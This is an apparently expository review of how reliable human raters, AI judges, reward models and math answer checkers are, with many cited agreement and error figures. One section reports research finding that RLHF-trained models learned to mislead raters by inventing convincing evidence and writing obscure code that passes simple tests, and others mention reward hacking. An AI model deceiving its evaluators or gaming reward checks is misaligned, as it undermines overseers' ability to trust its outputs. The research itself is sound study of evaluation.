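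A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained their labellers more closely and had them choose between two summaries. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same policy, the kind of comparison GRPO makes. Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed a comparison, either because discussion exposed mistakes or because one researcher persuaded the other.

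In the same study, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If everyone, including the researchers, erred independently at the same rate, 72% agreement would mean an error rate of about 17%, and a majority of three labellers would agree with the researchers 78% of the time. The observed 77% is close to that, so the labellers' mistakes look mostly independent, but this comparison can't reveal mistakes that the labellers and the researchers had in common.

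*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the labellers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group of labellers, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers also often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, so two of them could agree with each other and both reward a fabricated source.

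### Experts and AI judges on professional work

More recent studies use professionals as raters. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, includes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that 77.0% of the judgments were "met" and that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had two graders, so these figures imply a kappa of about 0.36. If each case has a right answer, at least 11% of the judgments are wrong, or about 13% if errors are independent.

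Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained little of their disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The wording of the criteria didn't explain much either. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously phrased, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. A developer could therefore get somewhat cleaner labels by writing more complete cases, although missing information still explained only about 3% of the variation.

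AI judges agree with the physicians about as well as the physicians agree with each other. The usual measure is macro F1, which averages accuracy scores for the "met" and "not met" verdicts. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' judgments but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. The original HealthBench grader, GPT-4.1, scores 0.709. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 and the physicians scored 0.672.

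If physicians err independently 13% of the time, two physicians agree only about 77% of the time, while a perfect grader would agree with each of them 87% of the time. A judge that only matches the agreement between physicians is therefore wrong as often as one physician, or about one time in eight. Some judges don't match even the agreement between physicians. On 52 HealthBench cases that *JHealthBench-L* (2026) examined while adapting the benchmark for Japan, AI graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other.

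The Japanese project also had a process for settling disputes. Its two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, and the final labels matched one of them at 0.858 and the other at 0.898 on a similar F1 measure. These scores fall short of 1 by 0.142 and 0.102, which add up to 24.4%, the share of items on which the physicians disagreed. This suggests that the process changed labels only where the physicians had disagreed, and that any mistake they both made is still in the final labels. Finding such mistakes requires experts to re-examine the tasks themselves.

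*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, covers work from 44 occupations. Professionals compared an AI model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, taking over an hour per comparison on average. Each grade was 1 if the rater preferred the model's work, 0 if the rater preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement was one minus the average difference between two grades, so grading by coin flip would give 50%. Agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an AI grader based on GPT-5.

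The five-point gap understates the difference in accuracy between the experts and the AI grader, because the experts' own mistakes lower both agreement rates. If we ignore ties and assume errors are independent, the rates imply that an expert is wrong about 18% of the time and the AI grader about 26%. The AI grader also agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it favours responses like its own. The experts may have guessed which work came from a model, since Patwardhan and colleagues note that Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

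How raters record their judgments can matter more than who the raters are. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, includes a study of answers written at three levels of quality. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect match) was 0.91 when attorneys compared answers in pairs but 0.15 when they scored them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 did worse than the attorneys when comparing pairs (0.38) and about the same with the rubric (0.20). An AI judge can therefore look as good as an expert because the rubric has lowered the expert's performance.

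Clarifying a rubric doesn't necessarily make AI judges agree more with experts, or even with one another. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested a procedure that clarifies a rubric without using human labels. On a set of news summaries, the procedure made AI judges agree more with one another but did not detectably change their agreement with expert ratings. On medical answers and dialogue, it did not clearly improve even the agreement between judges.

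### Shared errors among AI judges

Developers sometimes combine several AI judges, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. In the main task, each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct.

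For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors across the items. The average was 0.391. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect from the previous section gives the number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

The average of nine such judges is thus about as precise as the average of 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this equivalent number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

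All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely better than the best single judge (71.8%) and far below the 94% expected from independent judges. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than majority vote, at 70.7%. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more correlated.

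People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same label. Kohli found similar results, between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes, on two other sets of sentences and on a preference task, but did not test long responses or code.

More accurate judges may share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark for graders. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy but were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open models averaged 63% accuracy on the same comparisons but were equivalent to 3.75 independent votes.

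Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain much of the correlation between strong judges, because accurate judges all appear to err when the label is wrong. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently errs on 3% of items. The judges would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.59. Hossain and colleagues found that random label noise made little difference for the small models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels barely change the correlation.

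Using judges from different developers does not reliably reduce the errors they share. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Its 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, although in that study the panel did beat every individual judge.

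Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier judges, which raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-judge panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was still more accurate, at 93.3%, so a panel with more effective votes isn't always more accurate.

### Training on human approval

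Human raters' error rates can also change during training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people grade a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that humans are likely to approve of. In one task, 35 people had three minutes each to decide whether an answer about a long passage was correct. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to test a program. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers and had full test suites for the programs.

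Training barely improved the models' correctness, but people accepted wrong responses more often:

| Task and training reward | Human FPR before training | Human FPR after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

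Each comparison uses only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The raters put in at least as much effort the second time. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' own simple tests.

Raters on the programming task also tended to make the same errors. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with the true result. If their errors had been independent, the correlation between raters would have been about 0.49 squared, or 0.24.

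In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the original paper's training setup unrealistic and prone to reward hacking. In the question-answering task, the code cut each passage so short that the policy usually could not have found the answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the experiment with general preferences and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human grading or retrain the programming model. The original team replied that shortening inputs is common in practice, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to check a long text.

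The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It matters less for measuring raters' errors, because people in the study accepted more wrong responses from the trained models, whatever caused the change. An FPR measured on the untrained model would have been 18 to 24 percentage points too low for the trained one.

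## Accuracy benchmarks for reward models and judges

Developers choosing a reward model or an AI judge often compare candidates on an accuracy benchmark and seldom pay for an expert audit of each one. The benchmark is a fixed set of responses labeled to show which are better or correct. A very low score is a good reason to reject a grader, but among graders with decent scores, the ranking poorly predicts which one will train the best policy.

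### How a ranking benchmark works

Each item in a typical benchmark for reward models has a prompt, a "chosen" response labelled better, and one or more "rejected" responses labelled worse. The reward model scores each response separately and gets the item right if the chosen response scores highest. Accuracy is the share of items it gets right. Guessing would give 50% with one rejected response and 25% with three.

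Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. If two responses have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A 2-point gap means an 88% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred, whether the scores are 1 and 3 or 101 and 103. The scores therefore have no natural cut-off between right and wrong, which is why these benchmarks test rankings.

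### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people typed to chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks took their prompts from the tests that developers later use to evaluate the trained policy, which makes it hard to tell whether a benchmark score predicts performance on those tests. Malik and colleagues found no overlap between their prompts and 20 widely used tests.

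Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one chosen and three rejected responses, so random guessing scores 25%. The last column below gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest overall score in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | Flaw in the rejected responses | Basis for the labels | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with spot checks | 84.6% |
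| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | Programs that check the rule, plus a manual check | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Wrong answers | Majority vote among sampled answers, plus a manual check of every item | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Complying with a request the model should refuse | GPT-4o with rubrics, plus a manual check of every item | 96.7% |
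| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | The method of generating them, without a check of every item | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones | Manual check | 81.2% |

An example from Ties is "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between "red" and "green". Otherwise, training could push the policy towards one arbitrary right answer.

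The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. The Skywork model scored 84.1% overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%, although it was well ahead in math (89.8%). Because some domains have so few prompts, the overall score has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

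*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on an easier version of the benchmark, splitting each item into three pairs and leaving out Ties, which raises the guessing score to 50%. The chat version of GPT-5 scored highest, at 93.4%. The 6.6% of pairs it got wrong could come from anywhere between 6.6% and 19.8% of prompts, so it preferred the chosen response to all three rivals on between 80% and 93% of prompts.

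Some of the factuality labels may also be wrong, because they depend on two AI models agreeing, and AI judges often share errors. Malik and colleagues dropped the items on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total, and this probably removed many of the hardest items. In a little over half of the remaining factuality items, the rejected responses came from models instructed to insert subtle mistakes. Reward models caught these more reliably than mistakes that models make without being told to, so the factuality score probably overstates how well a reward model would catch a policy's own mistakes.

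### Benchmarks for single verdicts

An AI judge that accepts or rejects one response at a time needs a different kind of test. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct responses the judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones it rejects. It is a rescaled version of Youden's J:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2} = \frac{1 + J}{2}$$

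A score of 50% therefore means that the verdicts carry no information, however lopsided the mix of responses.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders that compare a response with a reference answer. The main set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, and at least two people labelled each question. The best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was 95.9% accurate, which corresponds to a J of about 0.92. The rule-based checker math-verify was 67.0% accurate. Judges were much less accurate without the reference answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 94.0% to 75.8%.

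Yan and colleagues also built a harder set. They generated about 1.45 million responses, had five AI judges grade them, and kept only cases where the judges split three to two. After human labelling, 1,000 responses remained, of which 709 were incorrect. The best judges scored 87.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely above the 70.9% that a grader would get by marking every response incorrect.

The scores of the five judges used to select the hard items are especially misleading. On each item, two or three of them were right, so their average accuracy during selection could not exceed 60%. They averaged 60.6% on the finished hard set, compared with 91% on the main set. Their low scores on the hard set result from how Yan and colleagues chose the items, so they can't be used to estimate how often these judges err in ordinary use.

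In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can tell if a response meets a single rubric criterion. They started with 20,685 criteria, had four AI judges grade each response against its whole rubric, and dropped every criterion on which the judges agreed. The judges then graded the remaining criteria one at a time. Those on which they now agreed became an easy set of 2,034 items. For the rest, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' explanations and gave their own verdicts. The 1,452 items on which these two models agreed became the hard set.

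On the hard test, the balanced accuracy of twelve judges ranged from 55.65% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.81% for o3, or a J of 0.11 to 0.70, though o3 had helped to set the labels. People who labelled 160 items from across the benchmark agreed with the AI labels only 85% of the time, so a judge that always matched those people would score only about 85%. The hard items are only 7% of the criteria Pan and colleagues started with, so a judge with a J of 0.11 on them could do much better on a normal rubric.

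The judge's prompt made a large difference. On a mix of easy and hard items, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it explained its reasoning and judged one criterion at a time, but 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. In another test, three judges graded the same model's responses. When they graded whole checklists without reasoning, the scores they gave ranged from 55% to 80%. When they reasoned and graded each criterion separately, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. A lab that grades whole checklists in one call to save money therefore can't rely on a benchmark score measured one criterion at a time.

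*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) extends this kind of test to longer work. Its 2,458 human-labeled items cover research answers that average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the trajectories of coding agents.

### Do the scores predict training results?

Large differences in benchmark scores seem to affect training results. Yan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with five different graders, whose VerifyBench scores ranged from 61% to 95%. The graders with high scores produced larger improvements, and training with low-scoring ones could leave the model worse than before.

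Malik and colleagues tested smaller differences and more graders. They first looked at best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. A model writes several responses and a reward model picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked.

They then trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, separately with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

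| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy, decent scores | 9 | 49.8% to 68.7% | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Matched to the policy, poor scores | 3 | 6.1% to 42.0% | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Different base model or training prompts | 5 | 65.6% to 72.9% | 54.5 to 58.5 |

Among reward models matched to the policy, all those that scored above about 50% on the benchmark worked equally well in training. The highest-scoring of the 17 reward models (72.9%) came from a different base model than the policy. It was also the best at picking among samples, but training with it raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. Across the 14 reward models that scored above 49%, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is about −0.7, because the mismatched models had some of the highest benchmark scores.

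Best-of-N sampling depends only on which response scores highest, while training also depends on how much the scores differ. The policy's responses also change as it learns.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy leaves out how far apart a reward model places the policy's own responses. They define accuracy for a prompt as the probability that the reward model *r* orders two responses *y* and *y′* in the same way as the intended reward *r\**:

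$$\text{accuracy} = P\big(\text{sign}[r(y) - r(y')] = \text{sign}[r^*(y) - r^*(y')]\big)$$

The pairs can come from any source, such as a benchmark or the policy itself. Reward variance always depends on the policy, because it is the variance of the scores *r(y)* over responses the policy writes.

Suppose a policy writes one of three responses to a prompt, each a third of the time, and we have two reward models:

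| | Intended reward | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Response C | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.00007 | 0.127 |

P ranks all three responses correctly, while Q ranks B and C in the wrong order. But if the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, a first small step of basic policy-gradient training raises the average intended reward 35 times as much with Q as with P. This is because Q scores the best response far above the other two, while P gives all three nearly the same score.

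Multiplying all of P's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model that still has low variance after rescaling mostly distinguishes between responses the policy rarely writes. For example, it might score expert essays far above gibberish but give nearly the same score to every essay the policy writes. The same reward model could work well for a different policy.

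They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, other things being equal. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. For a simplified policy like the one in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

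This argument is weaker for GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If a group contained one of each response, A would get nearly the same advantage from P (1.22) as from Q (1.40). The problem therefore applies most directly to algorithms that don't rescale rewards this way, such as RLOO, which Razin and colleagues used in their main experiments.

Those experiments trained the small language model Pythia-2.8B and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the intended reward. A version of ArmoRM with the same rankings but scores squeezed closer together was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. After one pass through the training data, the gain in intended reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy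 on the policy's own responses. These correlations cover only six reward models, including the one built to have low variance. Accuracy mattered more later in training, as gains from the inaccurate reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

The experiments also show that which reward model looks more accurate can depend on whose responses are in the benchmark. One reward model, trained on a standard preference dataset, ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly on that dataset but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. Another, trained on the policy's own responses, scored 63.0% on the standard dataset and 66.0% on the policy's pairs. A developer who relied on the standard dataset would have picked the first, although Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published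 error rates for verifiers also come from fixed sets of responses.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues compared two AI judges with nearly identical accuracy. On their pairwise version of RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% and RRM-32B, a model specially trained for judging, scored 88.5%. The two were also within a percentage point on two other benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B with the same settings, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, Qwen3-8B's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and general ability rose from 53.9 to 59.1, but Qwen3-8B's performance collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge.

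Lai and colleagues think the difference comes from the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, someone writes that a presentation went terribly. The better of two responses is kind and happens to use bullet points, while the other is clinical. A judge that picks the kind response because of its bullet points gets the item right, but in training it would reward bullet points.

One study tested whether judges reached correct verdicts for the right reasons. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each correct verdict, and the study checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same deciding factors. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, 36.7% failed this check, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Training a judge only on whether its verdicts were right could make its reasons worse. On another benchmark, such training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%,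 but the share of correct verdicts with a bad explanation rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

Across the graders Lai and colleagues used for training, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policy's final performance, depending on the benchmark. Counting a verdict as correct only if its explanation also passed the check raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. This result is promising, but it comes from a handful of graders, several of which they built themselves, and the one collapsed run could account for much of the correlation. Plain accuracy also varied little between graders, from 72.9% to 76.3% on one benchmark, so it could hardly have predicted much. In addition, a judge's written explanation may not be what determined its verdict.

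### Testing whether preferences survive small changes

Changing something that shouldn't matter is a more direct way to find out what a reward model responds to. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses ten such changes. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors, odd spacing or an irrelevant web link at the end. The other five alter the responses, for example by swapping words for synonyms, adding Markdown formatting or translating the text.

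For every pair of responses, they use the Bradley-Terry formula to calculate the reward model's confidence in the better response before and after the change. If confidence falls from 95% to 60%, the ranking is still right and accuracy stays the same, but the preference has become much weaker. The test then has three steps:

1. Calculate the drop in confidence for each pair, and divide the average drop by its standard error to get a test statistic.
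2. Flip the sign of each drop at random and recalculate the statistic, many times over. If the change had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as an equal rise, so the flipped versions show what chance alone can produce.
3. Calculate a p-value, which is roughly the share of flipped versions with a statistic at least as large as the real one.

Suppose confidence falls by an average of 3 percentage points over 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The statistic is 3/(10/√100) = 3, and chance would produce a value that large only about once or twice in 1,000 tries. Zang and colleagues also report the effect size, the average drop divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.3 here. Unlike the p-value, it doesn't change just because the auditor tests more pairs. Running ten tests on each of many reward models would produce some false alarms, so the researchers also apply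 a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses they report.

One audit covered 26 reward models, using chat prompts from an existing benchmark, RM-Bench. Translating the responses significantly reduced the confidence scores of 22 models. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the top score on RewardBench 2, had significant drops in confidence under six of the ten changes tested, including typing errors in the prompt and an irrelevant link. Starling-RM-34B had no significant drops.

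The test counts only drops in confidence as weaknesses. When Zang and colleagues made the responses longer or added Markdown formatting, the Skywork model became more confident, with effect sizes of −0.38 and −0.49. These increases are about as large as its drop for synonyms, and they also mean that its preferences depend on length and formatting. Some of the drops may be reasonable, since a synonym can change the meaning of a sentence.

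To test whether the audit predicts training results, Zang and colleagues picked five reward models with few weaknesses and five with many. They trained two policies with each, one on normal prompts and responses and one on altered versions, and GPT-5 judged which policy gave better answers. The more weaknesses a reward model had, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation more likely. Each policy was also compared only with the other policy trained with the same reward model, so the result measures how well training withstands these changes and can't be used to tell which reward model produces the best policy.

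## Testing answer checkers with known right and wrong answers

An auditor can apply a stricter version of this test to mathematics checkers, because they can rewrite an answer in ways that are certain to preserve its meaning. If "1/2" is right, so is "0.5". A checker that accepts only one has made a mistake, and the auditor can prove it without asking an expert.

### How an answer checker works

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and the policy's answer is 0.5. A typical checker takes three steps, and each can go wrong:

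1. It extracts the final answer, usually from a box that the prompt told the model to use. If the model forgets the box, a strict checker finds no answer, while a looser one that takes the last number in the response may pick up a number from a closing remark.
2. It normalizes the notation by removing differences such as extra spaces and alternative commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write mathematics. If it leaves a full stop in place, it may fail to read "0.5." as a number.
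3. It compares the result with the reference. Comparing characters would reject 0.5. Comparing decimal values would accept it, but these comparisons need a tolerance for rounding, and a tolerance of 0.01% would also accept 0.50004. Some checkers use algebra software to test whether the two expressions are equivalent.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) describes two checkers that rejected "C" because the reference was "(C)". Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that algebra software failed to match −4*n*i with −4i*n*, which differ only in the order of the symbols and the typeface of the i.

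### Rewriting the reference answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers systematically with rewritten answers, starting from 4,990 reference answers. About 3,000 came from existing mathematics datasets. Xin created the rest because forms such as sets and intervals were too rare in those datasets to test properly. A program then applied 43 kinds of rewrite, in 14 categories, to the reference answers.

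Rejecting a rewrite that preserves the answer's meaning is a proven false negative, and accepting a rewrite that changes it, for example by adding 1 to the answer, is a proven false positive. A third group of rewrites tests input that a checker may not have been designed to handle, such as the words "The answer is" before the number. Xin reported those results separately and didn't count them as errors. For the same reason, the main results for each checker leave out categories of notation that its developers don't claim it supports.

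The audit produced 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. Two were settings of Math-Verify, a library from Hugging Face, and a third was a string normalizer derived from the one in DeepSeekMath. The fourth tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra software.

| Checker | Meaning-preserving rewrites it claims to support | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
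| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 42% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 80% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87% |
| String normalizer | 28,570 | 95.2% | 87% |

The published range of 53.8% to 95.2% is based on slightly different sets of rewrites, because the checkers support different notation. The last column compares the checkers on the same set, using Xin's rejection rates for the unsupported categories. The gap between best and worst is then slightly larger, but the string normalizer no longer ranks first. Without the made-up answers, acceptance of supported rewrites ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

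The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it could parse. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7% of correct answers because it could not parse them. In a training run that gives no reward when parsing fails, those would also be false negatives, but fixing them would require a better parser, not a change to the comparison.

Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the default version of Math-Verify's failures on supported notation. For example, Math-Verify accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Xin concludes that most of the problem is untidy strings, which are easy to fix, rather than difficult mathematical grammar.

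That conclusion depends heavily on the mix of rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation changes made up half of them, 15,704 out of 31,266. This checker rejected 37.2% of those changes and a similar share of the set rewrites, 37.5%. Xin acknowledges that policies don't write all these forms equally often, and a model that boxes its answer will often put the full stop outside the box. Xin also calls the results a lower bound on the false negative rate for real responses, which contain further kinds of variation. But the real rate could be lower than the measured one if policies seldom write the forms that fail.

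The audit is more convincing about the effect of configuration. The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the meaning-preserving rewrites, though some of these were outside the plain-expression version's stated scope. The default version accepted every answer in scientific notation, while the plain-expression version accepted none. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* reports that Math-Verify failed to match two LaTeX commands for writing 1/4 that differ only in display size. In Xin's audit, the plain-expression version made the same mistake with 1/2, but the default did not. An error rate for Math-Verify therefore means little unless the paper also gives the settings.

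### A false positive that depends on size

The rewrites that add one to the answer exposed a different fault in the cascade. Its numerical step accepts an answer *a* for a reference *r* if

$$|a - r| \le 0.0001 \times |r|$$

An answer has to be within 0.01 of a reference value of 100. For a reference value of 10,000, it only has to be within 1, so 10,001 passes. For a reference value of 5 million, it can be off by 500.

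The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate of 16.0% therefore equals the share of test items with references of 10,000 or more, and could range from zero to 100% on a dataset with a different mix. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

Off-by-one mistakes are common in counting problems, so this checker error could repeatedly reward a flawed method, though only on tasks with large answers. Requiring whole numbers to match exactly would remove the error.

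### Re-checking rejected responses

An auditor can regrade the responses a checker rejected to estimate how often it wrongly rejects what a policy actually writes, which rewrites can't show. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *TinyV*, the source of the earlier finding that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in a large mathematics dataset four times, and kept the boxed answers that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, rejected. Two AI models regraded these, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it. People reviewed 200 of those responses and confirmed 199.

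Humans reviewed only the responses that both models had accepted, so the review can't show how many correct responses the models missed. Because both models had to agree, the 38.5% figure is more likely to be too low than too high. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an answer written as an interval when the reference uses an inequality.

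The 38% is a share of rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model gave about a million responses, four for each of more than 250,000 problems. If every response outside the 226,000 had been correct and accepted, the false negative rate would be about 10%. The actual rate was higher to the extent that some of those other responses were wrong or had no boxed answer.

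*StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad problems, shows how different the two measures can be. Its rule-based checker accepted 739 of 6,720 answers by the small model Qwen3-8B, and an AI judge then accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 rejected answers. That is 29% of rejections, a smaller share than in Xu and colleagues' audit. But if the judge was right, the checker rejected 1,753 of 2,492 correct answers, a false negative rate of 70%. Even if half of the judge's acceptances were wrong, the rate would be 54%.

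Xu and colleagues also re-graded responses during training. On average, about 20% of all responses were false negatives, and by the end about half of the prompts had produced at least one. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct response to 50% of prompts, while the AI graders found none for 35%. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all zero, so the checker's errors left it with fewer prompts to learn from. These rates are probably higher than in an ordinary run, because Xu and colleagues chose prompts with low measured pass rates, which can mean either that the prompt is hard or that the checker keeps rejecting good answers to it.

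### Rules and models compared

A language model that sees the reference answer can recognize equivalent forms that no programmer anticipated, but it may also accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, Cai and colleagues found 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker. An AI judge in the same study had higher rates of both errors, as the table below shows.

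A checker can have false positives even if a test finds none. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict rule-based checker with an 8-billion-parameter judge on 400 responses. Whenever they disagreed, the judge had accepted a response that the checker had not. The paper found no false positives from the checker and gives an upper limit of 0.75%. This comes from the rule of three, which says that after zero events in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. But only wrong responses can become false positives, so *n* should count only those when calculating the false positive rate. If half of the 400 were wrong, the limit would be 1.5%.

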